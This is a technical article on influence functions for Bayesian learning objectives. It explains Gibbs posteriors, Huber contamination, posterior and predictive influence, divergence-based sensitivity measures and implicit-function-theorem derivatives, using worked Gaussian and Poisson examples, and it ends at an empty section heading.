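# Influence functions for Bayesian learning objectives: how one contaminated training point shifts a predictive distribution

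## What is being learned when a model learns a distribution?

An influence function measures how fast a learned result changes as one added training point gains weight in the data. It comes from robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong. The classical examples concern a single learned number, such as an average. Bayesian methods learn a probability distribution over a model's possible parameter values and predict by averaging over it. One bad point can therefore move the distribution's centre, change its width, or both. Calculating these changes requires an exact statement of what the method learns.

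### Ten readings of one quantity

Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity θ ten times with an instrument whose noise has variance 1, and the readings average 1.

The *prior*, π, is the distribution over θ held before seeing any data. Take it to be N(0, 10), a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, which is wide enough to leave nearly everything to the readings. The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability density of a reading x if the true value is θ, here N(θ, 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every reading and rescales the product so that the total probability is one:

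$$q(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The result, q, is the *posterior*. With normal distributions the product is again normal, and Murphy (2007) derives its mean and variance in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*. The formulas are simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance, because precisions add. The prior contributes 0.1 and each of the ten readings contributes 1, so the total precision is 10.1 and the posterior variance is 1/10.1 = 0.0990. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the data mean, weighted by precision, which gives (0.1 × 0 + 10 × 1)/10.1 = 0.990. The prior moves the estimate about one per cent of the way from the data mean to zero.

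To predict an eleventh reading, average the predictions of all the possible values of θ, each weighted by its posterior density:

$$p(x_{\text{new}} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(x_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This is the *predictive distribution*. It is normal with mean 0.990 and variance 1.099, which is the noise variance (1) plus the posterior variance (0.099). More readings would shrink only the posterior variance.

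### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

The same posterior also solves a minimisation problem. Take any candidate distribution q over θ and charge it two costs. One is its expected log loss, meaning −log p(x | θ) summed over the readings and averaged over q. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, KL(q‖π) = E_q[log(q/π)], which is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise. The Bayesian posterior has the lowest total cost of all distributions:

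$$q^* = \arg\min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) \Big\}$$

Statisticians usually credit this result to the econometrician Arnold Zellner, though Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, trace it to 1975 work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan.

We can check this by hand with the ten readings. Let the candidate be N(m, s²). Leaving out constants, its expected log loss is 5(m − 1)² + 5s², and its KL divergence from the prior is m²/20 + s²/20 − ½ log s². Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives m = 10/10.1 and s² = 1/10.1, as before. Without the KL term, the minimum is at m = 1 and s² = 0, so the distribution collapses onto the sample average. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that, in general, the minimiser without this penalty is a point mass at the parameter value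 that best fits the data.

Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, reached the result by comparing the information that enters an update with the information that leaves it. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are the posterior q and the overall probability of the data. If we measure each as an expected log density under q, output minus input equals the KL divergence of q from the Bayesian posterior. This difference is zero only when q is the Bayesian posterior, so Zellner described Bayes' rule as 100% efficient.

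The published comments on the paper were mixed. E. T. Jaynes thought it potentially important. Bruce Hill doubted that conserving this quantity was essential to the Bayesian approach, and José Bernardo did not find the measure of information in the likelihood convincing. In *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) similarly object that the uniqueness of Bayes' rule follows from the chosen measure of information. Under that measure, a rule that placed more belief near the true value than Bayes' rule does would still count as worse. This is a fair objection to calling Bayes' rule the optimal way to process information, but influence functions require only that the posterior minimises this cost, which remains true.

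The optimisation view also helps when the data are contaminated. Bayes' rule, read as a law of probability, assumes that the data came from the model at some value of θ. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the minimisation does not require this assumption. The user only has to accept the two terms being minimised as a sensible way to judge a posterior.

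### The general objective

Once Bayes' rule is a minimisation, its parts become replaceable. The general *regularised objective* is

$$J(q; P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[R(q, x)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, D(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here P is the distribution of the data, normally the empirical distribution P_n, which puts weight 1/n on each training point. R(q, x) is the loss of q on the point x, D is a divergence, and λ, the *inverse temperature*, sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. In ordinary Bayes, R is the expected log loss, D is the KL divergence and λ = n. *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (Futami, Sato and Sugiyama, 2017) uses this averaged form of the Bayes objective, and multiplying through by n recovers the sum above.

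Someone who sets up such a problem has to choose a loss, a divergence and a family of distributions to search. Knoblauch and colleagues organise the whole subject around these choices. They use the name *generalised variational inference* when the family is small enough for a computer to handle.

The usual loss is the log loss. Jewson gives the standard argument for it, which is that no other proper scoring rule depends solely on the probability assigned to what happened. A scoring rule is proper if the average loss is lowest when the model matches the source of the data. But −log p goes to infinity as p goes to zero, so a single very improbable point can outweigh many ordinary ones. Robust losses grow more slowly on such points. The loss need not involve a probability model. For instance, one can use |θ − x| to learn about a median. The loss can also score the averaged prediction instead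 of averaging the scores of the individual models.

The argument for the KL divergence is that it makes updating coherent. Updating on five readings and then on the other five should give the same posterior as updating on all ten together, and in the example it does, since 0.1 + 5 + 5 = 10.1 in any order. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) recounts a 2016 result by Bissiri and colleagues that, within a broad class of differentiable divergences, only multiples of KL meet this requirement.

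Choosing λ is harder because a general loss has no natural scale, unlike a likelihood, whose probabilities must add up to one. As Jewson explains, doubling a loss doesn't change which parameter value minimizes it, but does change the width of the posterior. Much of the literature sets the scale by multiplying the summed loss by a *learning rate* w, which is λ/n in the notation above. Halving the weight of the ten readings, so that λ = 5, gives a posterior mean of 0.980 and a variance of 0.196, about twice the Bayesian variance. Practitioners mostly use w below 1, to guard against overconfidence when the model is wrong.

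### Exact and restricted solutions

In one important case the minimiser has an explicit formula. Suppose that D is the KL divergence, that the search covers all distributions, and that the loss is linear in q, which means R(q, x) = E_q[ℓ(θ, x)] for some loss ℓ on individual parameter values. Then

$$q^*(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(\theta)\exp\{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, x)]\}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability one, assuming it is finite. This is the *Gibbs form*, and statisticians call q* a Gibbs posterior or generalised posterior. The proof takes one line. Substituting the formula into the objective gives

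$$\lambda J(q; P) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \log Z$$

and since Z does not depend on q, the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, at q = q*.

In the Gibbs form, each training point contributes one factor, exp{−(λ/n) ℓ(θ, x_i)}. To remove a point, we divide out its factor and rescale. Montcho and colleagues prove that this gives the posterior learned from the remaining data alone, provided the learning rate stays the same.

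The formula holds for a neural network but is rarely usable in practice, because nobody can compute Z over millions of weights. The usual remedy is to search only within a family of distributions q_φ, where φ is a manageable list of numbers. A common family gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, so φ lists the means and variances. With the KL divergence and a linear loss, this is *variational inference*. The identity for λJ shows that the search finds the member of the family closest to q* in KL divergence.

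The closest member of the family can still be some way from the exact posterior. Suppose that, for the ten readings, the family contains only normal distributions with variance 1, so that φ is just the mean. The best φ is 0.990, which matches the exact posterior mean. But the variance is fixed at 1, whereas the exact posterior variance is 0.0990, so the predictive variance is 2 instead of 1.099. The input and output information in Zellner's framework then differ by 3.39 nats.

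We can find how contamination changes a Gibbs posterior by substituting the changed data distribution into its formula. A restricted minimiser usually has no such formula, so any account of how φ responds to new data has to start from the condition that the gradient of J with respect to φ is zero at the minimiser.

### Contaminated data

The standard model of partly bad data is *Huber's contamination model*, or the gross-error model, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The data come from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q can be any distribution. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes each sample as a clean draw with probability 1 − ε and an outlier from the noise distribution with probability ε.

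So the number of bad points is random. With ten readings and ε = 0.1, the expected number of bad readings is one, but there is a 35% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) contrasts this with replacing a fixed number of points, which removes the randomness in the count. Under either scheme, a constant ε does lasting harm. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because consistent estimation is impossible when ε is constant, which means that in general no amount of data brings the estimate to the truth.

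Influence functions use a stripped-down version with no randomness left in it. All of the contamination sits on one point z, and the clean distribution is the training set itself:

$$P_\varepsilon = (1 - \varepsilon)P_n + \varepsilon\,\delta_z$$

where δ_z is a point mass at z. Setting ε = 1/(n + 1) gives exactly the empirical distribution of the training set with z added, so for ten readings one extra point corresponds to ε = 1/11, or about 0.09. Ordinary Bayes on eleven readings would also raise λ from 10 to 11. Holding λ fixed keeps the total weight of the data constant, so that ε is the only thing that varies.

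Papers in this literature use conflicting notation. Futami and colleagues use λ for what is φ above, and other papers write the contamination level as δ or η. From here on, ε is the contamination weight and λ is the inverse temperature. The symbols β, γ and t appear only as the orders of robust losses, which determine how strongly those losses discount improbable points.

A contaminating point may be an outlier, a mislabelled point or a poisoned point, and these terms mean different things. An *outlier* is a point to which the fitted model gives very low probability. Whether a point is an outlier therefore depends on both the point and the model, and Jewson observes that the poor fit may come from a blunder in the data or from a model that lacks a component the data have.

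Conversely, many errors are not outliers. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, distinguished clear outliers from "hidden contamination", which is usually impossible to detect. Suppose someone misplaces the decimal point when recording a true reading of 1.2. Recorded as 12, it lies more than ten standard deviations from the predictive mean, but recorded as 0.12, it lies less than one away, and no test on that reading alone would flag it. Hampel collected reports from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5–10% wrong values seemed to be the rule in data sets of the time.

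A *mislabelled point* has an uncorrupted input but a wrong response, so it can only occur where the data are input-response pairs, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies this kind of error separately from Huber's model, which can corrupt inputs as well. It also distinguishes wrong responses that ignore the input from those that depend on it. An annotator who clicks at random makes the first kind of error, and one who confuses wolves with huskies makes the second.

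A *poisoned point* is one that an adversary chose in order to change what the model learns. It may have a correct label and look ordinary. For example, an adversary who wanted to raise the estimate of θ could add a reading of 2.5. About 15% of genuine readings would fall at least that far from the predictive mean.

Huber's model fixes the bad distribution in advance, whereas an adversary may be able to look at the data before choosing how to corrupt it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) argues that a learner who can withstand malicious noise can also withstand Huber contamination. Whenever the malicious adversary can corrupt a sample, it can draw the replacement from Huber's outlier distribution, and the resulting data sets have the same distribution as under Huber contamination. The argument does not work in reverse, so a guarantee against Huber contamination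 need not cover a deliberate attack. In the formula for P_ε, though, a typing error and an attacker's chosen example both enter as a location z with a weight ε.

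## How is the influence of one training point defined?

Let T(P) stand for any quantity that a method learns from a data distribution P, such as the posterior mean or the predictive density at some value. The training set alone gives T(P_n). Moving a fraction ε of the weight onto a point z gives T(P_ε). The *influence function* is the slope of T at the moment the contamination begins:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T(P_\varepsilon) - T(P_n)}{\varepsilon}$$

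Frank Hampel developed this definition in a 1968 thesis and a 1974 paper, for ordinary estimators rather than posteriors. It is a directional, or Gâteaux, derivative of T. Each location z sets a different direction, so the derivative can differ from one z to another. Futami and colleagues describe it as the relative bias that contamination at z causes.

The ten readings from the previous section make a good test case because every quantity has a formula. Contamination changes the average of the data from 1 to 1 + ε(z − 1). With λ held at 10, the posterior mean becomes 10[1 + ε(z − 1)]/10.1, so its influence function is 0.990(z − 1), which is 9.90 for a stray reading of z = 11. This is a rate per unit of ε, so at ε = 1/11, the weight of one extra reading among eleven, the mean moves by 9.90/11 = 0.900, from 0.990 to 1.890. The posterior variance stays at 0.0990 because in this model it depends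 on the total weight of the readings and not on their values.

### From a slope to an estimate of bias

The definition puts all the contamination on one point, but real contamination usually has many values. The *von Mises expansion*, which plays the role of a Taylor series for functions of a distribution, covers the general case. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, state it for any distribution G close to the starting one:

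$$T(G) = T(P_n) + \int \mathrm{IF}(x)\, d(G - P_n)(x) + \text{remainder}$$

If T is smooth enough, the remainder shrinks faster than the distance between G and P_n. The average of the influence function over the training set is zero, because moving weight from P_n to P_n changes nothing. So if a fraction ε of the data comes from a bad distribution Q, the formula reduces to

$$T(G) - T(P_n) \approx \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\mathrm{IF}(x)]$$

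The left side is the *bias* due to contamination, meaning the difference from the clean-data result, which may itself be wrong about the world. To first order, the effects of bad points add up and can cancel. If half the bad readings are 11 and half are −9, their influences are 9.90 and −9.90 and the posterior mean does not move. If the influence function never exceeds some limit B in size, the approximate bias is at most εB, whatever Q is, which is why so much of the literature is about whether influence is bounded.

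For the posterior mean of the ten readings, the remainder is exactly zero because the mean is linear in the data distribution. A zero remainder is unusual. For the posterior average of θ², the influence function at z = 11 is 19.6, which gives a change of 1.78 at ε = 1/11, but the actual change is 2.59. The missing 0.81 is the square of the shift in the mean, a second-order term that a first derivative doesn't include.

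### Contaminating, upweighting, replacing and deleting

People use "the influence of a point z" for the effect of any of four operations on the data. *Contaminating* moves weight onto z and takes it proportionally from all the other points, so the total weight stays fixed. *Upweighting* raises the weight of z and leaves the other weights alone, so the total grows. Raising the weight of a new point from 0 to 1 adds it to the data. *Replacing* swaps one training point for z, and *deleting* removes a point.

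The table shows each operation applied to the Gaussian example, where an ordinary reading has one unit of weight. The replacement assumes that one of the original ten readings was exactly 1.

| Operation | Total weight of the data | Change in posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminate at z = 11 with ε = 1/11 | stays at 10 | +0.900 | stays at 0.0990 |
| Add a reading of 11 | 10 to 11 | +0.902 | 0.0990 to 0.0901 |
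| Replace a reading of 1 by 11 | stays at 10 | +0.990 | stays at 0.0990 |
| Delete the 11 from the eleven readings | 11 to 10 | −0.902 | 0.0901 to 0.0990 |

Contaminating the data with a point and adding the point give nearly the same mean but different variances. In ordinary Bayes, an eleventh reading counts as more evidence and reduces the posterior variance by 9%, even if the reading is wrong. Contamination at fixed λ excludes this effect by construction, so measuring how an extra point changes the model's confidence requires either the upweighting derivative or a λ that rises with n.

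Upweighting overestimates the shift in this example. If the new reading has weight w and the others have weight 1, the posterior mean is (10 + 11w)/(10.1 + w). Its derivative at w = 0 is 0.991, so extrapolating to w = 1 gives a shift of 0.991, while the true shift is 0.902. The contamination derivative came much closer because it is multiplied by a smaller step. In units of ε, the two derivatives are nearly equal, at 9.91 for upweighting and 9.90 for contamination. The step is 1/10 for upweighting, which counts the new reading as a fraction of the ten old ones, and 1/11 for contamination, which counts it as a fraction of all eleven.

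Deleting the stray reading moves w from 1 to 0 along the same curve. The derivative at w = 1, where all eleven readings have full weight, is 0.821, which understates the effect of the deletion, while the derivative at w = 0 overstates it. With thousands of points the difference between the two derivatives would usually be negligible, but it can remain significant for a very unusual point.

Marusic and colleagues give every observation its own non-negative weight. The weighted empirical distribution can have a total other than one, so it need not be a probability distribution. In large samples, unequal weights change where the posterior is centred, whereas a common weight, such as the learning rate, changes only its width.

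### What can be differentiated

The definition works for any T, but different choices of T answer different questions.

The **parameters φ** of a restricted posterior are the most direct choice. The implicit function theorem gives their derivative even when the optimum has no closed-form formula. If the family is all normal distributions, φ is the mean and variance, and the influence at z = 11 is 9.90 for the mean and zero for the variance. The influence on φ does not by itself show how much the predictions change. In the previous section, we also fitted a family with variance fixed at 1. Its mean has the same influence function, but its predictive distribution is wider, so the same shift changes the predictions less. In neural networks, different parameter values can even give identical predictions.

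The **posterior density at θ** gives the posterior influence function:

$$\mathrm{PIF}(z, \theta) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, q_\varepsilon(\theta)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

The influence function depends on the contaminating point z and the parameter value θ. It integrates to zero over all θ, since probability gained at some values must be lost at others. For the ten readings it equals 10(z − 1)(θ − 0.990)q(θ), so a stray reading above 1 lowers the density where θ is below 0.990 and raises it where θ is above 0.990.

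This derivative approximates finite changes poorly. One posterior standard deviation above the mean, the density is 0.77, and at z = 11 its derivative is 24.2. Extrapolating to ε = 1/11 gives a density of 2.97, but the true density falls to 0.22 because the whole posterior has moved almost three standard deviations. On the other side of the mean, extrapolation gives −1.43, which is impossible for a density. Yet the same contamination moves the posterior mean by exactly the amount that the derivative implies.

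The size of the posterior influence function also depends on the sample size n. Marusic and colleagues note that the function makes sense only for finite samples, since the posterior collapses to a single point with unlimited data. At one standard deviation above the mean, the relative rate of change of the density is 31.5 for ten readings and 316 for a thousand readings with the same average, while the influence on the mean only rises from 9.90 to 10.0. A similar shift in the mean is larger relative to the width of a narrower posterior, though ε also shrinks as points are added.

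A **posterior expectation**, the average of some function h(θ), has the influence function

$$\int h(\theta)\, \mathrm{PIF}(z, \theta)\, d\theta$$

which for losses linear in q turns out to be a covariance under the posterior. Marusic and colleagues point out that a bounded posterior influence function does not automatically make this integral bounded, even for the posterior mean, because h(θ) = θ grows without limit.

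They also derive the influence on posterior quantiles. A posterior median need not resist outliers the way an ordinary sample median does. In the Gaussian example, the posterior shifts without changing shape, so every quantile has the same influence function as the mean, 0.990(z − 1). Reporting the posterior median instead of the mean therefore gives no protection against the stray reading.

The **predictive density** at a new value y is a posterior expectation, with h(θ) = p(y | θ), and its derivative is the predictive influence. Dividing this influence by the predictive density gives the influence on the **log-likelihood of a test point**, which is often the quantity of practical interest. For the ten readings, the influence on the log-likelihood is 0.901(z − 1)(y − 0.990). Its sign depends on the test point, so the stray reading of 11 makes a test reading of 2 more probable and a test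 reading of 0 less probable.

| Test reading | Change in log-likelihood from the derivative, ε = 1/11 | True change |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | +0.827 | +0.459 |
| y = 0 | −0.811 | −1.179 |

In both rows the derivative is too optimistic by 0.369 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This error is the same for every y and exactly equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictive distributions.

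### Comparing two whole distributions

The KL divergence from the old predictive distribution to the new one is the average loss in log-likelihood on readings drawn from the old one. Over such readings, the first-order gains and losses cancel, leaving only second-order terms. At z = 11 the divergence is 44.6ε². Its slope at ε = 0 is zero for every z, so an influence function for the KL divergence would be useless. Measuring influence with KL requires making a finite change to the data and comparing the two predictive distributions.

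Statisticians compared finite changes before anyone took the derivative of a posterior. Dennis Cook's distance, from 1977, measures how far the fitted values of a linear regression move when one case is deleted. In 1995, Peng and Dey applied case deletion to Bayesian models, using KL and other divergences between the posteriors with and without the case.

Kurtek and Bharath (2014), in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis with Fisher-Rao Metric*, object that KL has no natural scale and depends on the order of its arguments. Between a standard normal distribution and a skewed version of it, they found a divergence of 6.67 in one direction and 0.55 in the other. They propose the *Fisher–Rao distance*:

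$$d(p_0, p_1) = \arccos \int \sqrt{p_0(\theta)\, p_1(\theta)}\; d\theta$$

The square root of a probability density behaves like a vector of length one, and d is the angle between two such vectors. Swapping the two densities doesn't change d, which is 0.67 for the pair just mentioned and never exceeds π/2, or about 1.571.

Kurtek and Bharath compared the measures on a regression that predicts survival time from blood-clotting scores, liver tests and other variables in 54 cases. Cook's distance, with its usual cut-off, flagged no cases. The KL measure flagged seven, using the threshold of 0.25 that Peng and Dey suggest. The Fisher–Rao distance exceeded 0.7 for case 17 and 0.3 for eight others. Case 17 also stood out visually under Cook's distance, so much of the disagreement is about the threshold rather than which case matters most. Nobody knows how many cases are truly influential, so the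 comparison can't show which threshold is best.

Bayesian statisticians came to use the derivative separately. In *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities*, Hooker and Vidyashankar (2011; journal version 2014) studied how contamination affects the posterior mean. They had replaced the log-likelihood with measures of the mismatch between the model and a smoothed version of the data, such as the Hellinger distance, and wanted to know whether the result resisted outliers. *Divergence-based Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Directional Data via von Mises-Fisher models* (2025) follows them in studying the posterior mean at a fixed sample size, but for data that are directions.

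According to Marusic and colleagues, Ghosh and Basu (2016) were the first to derive an influence function for the posterior. *On Robust Pseudo-Bayes Estimation for the Independent Non-homogeneous Set-up* (2019) calls their measure a "pseudo influence function" and interprets it as the relative change in the density. Its average under the posterior is zero. In the Gaussian example, this relative version is 10(z − 1)(θ − 0.990), which is unbounded in θ even for a fixed z. The derivative of the density itself approaches zero in the tails because the density does. Whether influence is bounded can therefore depend on which version is used.

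Matsubara and colleagues, in *Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Intractable Likelihoods* (2021), use the unscaled derivative and call a posterior *globally bias-robust* if that derivative stays below a fixed limit for all z and θ. This definition has become common. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) applies it to a posterior over both the model and the contamination.

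Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) later used the name "posterior influence function" for a different quantity. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, they replace one observed response with an arbitrary value and take the KL divergence from the original posterior to the contaminated one. For standard Gaussian process regression, which learns a distribution over whole functions, they prove that this divergence is a constant times the square of the change in the response. The same relationship holds for the ten readings. Changing one reading by d gives a divergence of d²/20.2 nats, so replacing a 1 with an 11 gives 4.95 nats. The divergence for the predictive distribution is only 0.446 nats, because that distribution also includes the instrument's noise, which makes it wider and so less affected by the same shift in the mean.

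*Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses the KL version for models that predict several outputs at once, corrupting a response in one output and measuring the change in another. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) compare the two definitions in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*. They prefer the KL version because it is easier to interpret, but note that it is often hard to compute and less widely used. Their preference seems reasonable for a single replaced point of known size. The derivative is more practical in that one fitted model can be used for every candidate z, and it also keeps the direction of the change, which a divergence discards.

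### Unbounded derivatives and bounded distances

Some distances between distributions have a maximum. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it can never exceed 1. Even so, the derivative of a predictive density can be as large as one likes. Here is what happens to the predictive distribution of the ten readings at ε = 1/11 when the stray reading moves from 11 to 101:

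| Measure | z = 11 | z = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in predictive mean | 0.900 | 9.00 |
| Change in predictive variance | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.369 | 36.9 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.423 | 1.571 |
| Total variation distance | 0.332 | 1.000 |
| Total variation extrapolated from its slope at ε = 0 | 0.343 | 3.43 |

At z = 11 the slope gives almost the right total variation distance, but at z = 101 it gives 3.43, although the distance cannot exceed 1. The slope is correct for very small ε, where the distance grows at a rate of 0.377(z − 1), but this growth has to level off before the distance reaches 1. The farther away z is, the sooner the growth levels off, and the range of ε over which the slope is useful shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(z − 1). The limits in ε and z do not commute, because the rate at ε = 0 grows without bound as z moves away, while the distance at a fixed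 positive ε approaches 1.

A distance with an upper bound is therefore a poor test of robustness. Under total variation or Fisher–Rao distance, even ordinary Bayes with Gaussian noise would count as robust, since no outlier could push the distance past its maximum. Altamirano and colleagues allow other divergences in place of KL only if they have no uniform upper bound. An upper bound also hides differences among bad outcomes. Both distances are nearly at their maximum by z = 101, so a reading of 1,001 would barely increase them, though it would move the predictive mean ten times as far.

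Hooker and Vidyashankar had raised a related difficulty with infinitesimal contamination. For the robust posteriors they studied, the posterior mean behaves like a standard robust estimator when n is large and the contamination level and outlier location are fixed. This can fail as the contamination level goes to zero or the outlier goes to infinity, the limits that define the classical measures. They propose dividing the change in the posterior mean by a fixed contamination level instead. For the ten readings, this gives 0.990(z − 1) at every level, the same as the derivative, so ordinary Bayes with Gaussian noise is not robust by their measure either.

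## How does the implicit function theorem give the derivative?

The ten readings have an explicit posterior mean, so we could differentiate it directly. Most restricted posteriors have no such formula. Their parameters are simply whatever minimises the contaminated objective:

$$\phi^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\phi J_\varepsilon(\phi), \qquad J_\varepsilon(\phi) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[R(q_\phi, x)] + \varepsilon R(q_\phi, z) + \frac{1}{\lambda} D(q_\phi \,\|\, \pi)$$

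A small change to the example is enough to lose the formula. Suppose the data are the numbers of calls an office receives in each of ten hours, with an average of 3. The standard model for counts is the Poisson distribution. If its rate is e^θ, the log loss is e^θ − xθ plus a term without θ. Keep the prior N(0, 10) and λ = 10, and search over normal distributions with mean m and variance v. The expected loss is e^{m+v/2} − xm, and setting the derivatives of J to zero gives two equations:

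$$e^{m+v/2} - 3 + \frac{m}{100} = 0, \qquad 10\,e^{m+v/2} + 0.1 = \frac{1}{v}$$

Solving these equations numerically gives m = 1.078 and v = 0.0333, but they have no closed-form solution. The implicit function theorem still gives the derivatives of m and v, using only the equations themselves.

### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose that F(ε, φ) = 0 is a system with as many equations as there are numbers in φ, and that φ₀ solves it at ε = 0. If F is continuously differentiable and the matrix ∂F/∂φ is invertible at that point, then for every small ε there is exactly one solution φ(ε) near φ₀. This solution is differentiable, with

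$$\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \varepsilon}$$

*Robust PACm* (Zecchin, Park and colleagues) takes F to be the gradient of the objective with respect to φ, so ∂F/∂φ is the Hessian. The theorem applies if the objective is smooth, the optimum is in the interior of the allowed region, and the Hessian is invertible.

*Smoothness* means that J has continuous second derivatives. Some losses, such as |θ − x|, have kinks, and so do neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) warns that the matrix software returns at such a kink follows a convention and may not behave like a true Hessian. Averaging over a posterior often removes the kinks. For example, if q is normal with standard deviation s, the average of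 |θ − x| is a smooth function of q's mean, and its second derivative is twice the density of q at x.

The optimum must be *interior* because the gradient need not be zero at a boundary. Suppose the posterior mean of the ten readings may not exceed 0.9. The best allowed mean is then 0.9, and a stray reading of 11 would only move the unconstrained optimum further above the limit, so its influence is zero instead of 9.90. Variances have a boundary at zero, which is one reason software often optimises the logarithm of the variance.

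*Invertibility* of the Hessian is the condition most likely to fail. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, assume a strict local minimum and infer that the Hessian is positive definite, but a strict minimum doesn't guarantee this. The function φ⁴/4 has a strict minimum at zero, where its second derivative is zero. Adding −εφ moves the minimum to ε^{1/3}, which has infinite slope at ε = 0.

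One can check numerically whether a particular model's Hessian is invertible. *Ensuring Semantics in Weights of Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) does this for networks that each represent a single image or shape. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the smallest singular values of the Hessians were about 3 × 10⁻⁵, well above the single-precision rounding error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. These matrices are invertible but nearly singular. The inverse multiplies a gradient in the flattest direction by about 33,000, so a small error in that direction becomes a large one.

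### Differentiating the optimality condition

At the minimiser, the gradient of the contaminated objective is zero for every small ε:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\nabla_\phi R(q_\phi, x)] + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\phi R(q_\phi, z) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\phi D(q_\phi\|\pi) = 0 \quad \text{at } \phi = \phi^*(\varepsilon)$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to ε, which appears in two places. It appears directly in the weights (1 − ε) and ε, and indirectly through φ*(ε). The chain rule gives

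$$\nabla^2_\phi J_\varepsilon(\phi^*(\varepsilon))\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\phi R(q_\phi, z) - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\nabla_\phi R(q_\phi, x)] = 0$$

Setting ε = 0, writing H for the Hessian of J₀ at φ*(0) and solving for the derivative gives the influence function:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\Big[R(q_\phi, z) - \mathbb{E}_{P_n} R(q_\phi, x)\Big]$$

There is a second form. On clean data, the average gradient of the loss must cancel the gradient of the prior penalty, or φ* would not be a minimum. Replacing E∇R by −(1/λ)∇D gives

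$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = -H^{-1}\Big[\nabla_\phi R(q_\phi, z) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\phi D(q_\phi\|\pi)\Big]$$

In this form, only the gradient of the loss at z depends on the location of the contamination. The penalty's gradient is constant in z, and H comes from the clean data and the prior. So if H is invertible, the influence on φ is bounded in z exactly when ∇R(q_φ, z) is.

The inverse Hessian converts a push on the parameters into movement. A parameter moves far if the objective is nearly flat in its direction. The prior penalty adds curvature to H, which matters most where the data provide little. For example, in a regression with two coefficients where the second feature is zero in every training example, the data provide no curvature for the second coefficient. With a prior variance of 10 and λ = 10, the penalty provides a curvature of 0.01, so a push of 5 on that coefficient has an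 influence of 5/0.01 = 500.

If the family is normal and the loss is linear in q, the gradient of R with respect to the mean is the average over q of the score function, which is the gradient of the point's loss with respect to θ. The gradient with respect to the variance is half the average second derivative of that loss. For Gaussian readings this second derivative is 1 wherever the reading lies, so a stray reading shifts the posterior mean without changing the variance.

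### Two numerical checks

For the ten readings, with the normal family N(m, v), the averaged objective is, apart from constants,

$$J(m, v) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[(x-m)^2] + \tfrac12 v + \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[\tfrac{m^2}{20} + \tfrac{v}{20} - \tfrac12\log v\Big]$$

The objective's second derivative in m is 1.01, with 1 from the data and 0.01 from the prior. The mixed derivative in m and v is zero. The gradient of the loss in m is m − z at the contaminating point and m − 1 on average, so the bracket, which is the difference between them, is 1 − z. The influence on the mean is therefore (z − 1)/1.01 = 0.990(z − 1), which agrees with direct differentiation. The gradient in v is ½ at every point, so the influence on v is zero.

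The call counts show what the theorem adds. The difference between the loss gradients is again zero in v, but the Hessian now links the two parameters:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2.999 & 1.495 \\ 1.495 & 45.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

Solving the system gives an influence of 0.339(z − 3) on m and −0.0111(z − 3) on v. An unusually high count therefore makes the posterior narrower, although the contamination directly affects only the mean. For z = 12 and ε = 1/11, the derivative gives a rise of 0.277 in m and a fall of 0.0091 in v. Solving the contaminated equations in full gives a rise of 0.245 and a fall of 0.0071.

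### Signs in the published formulas

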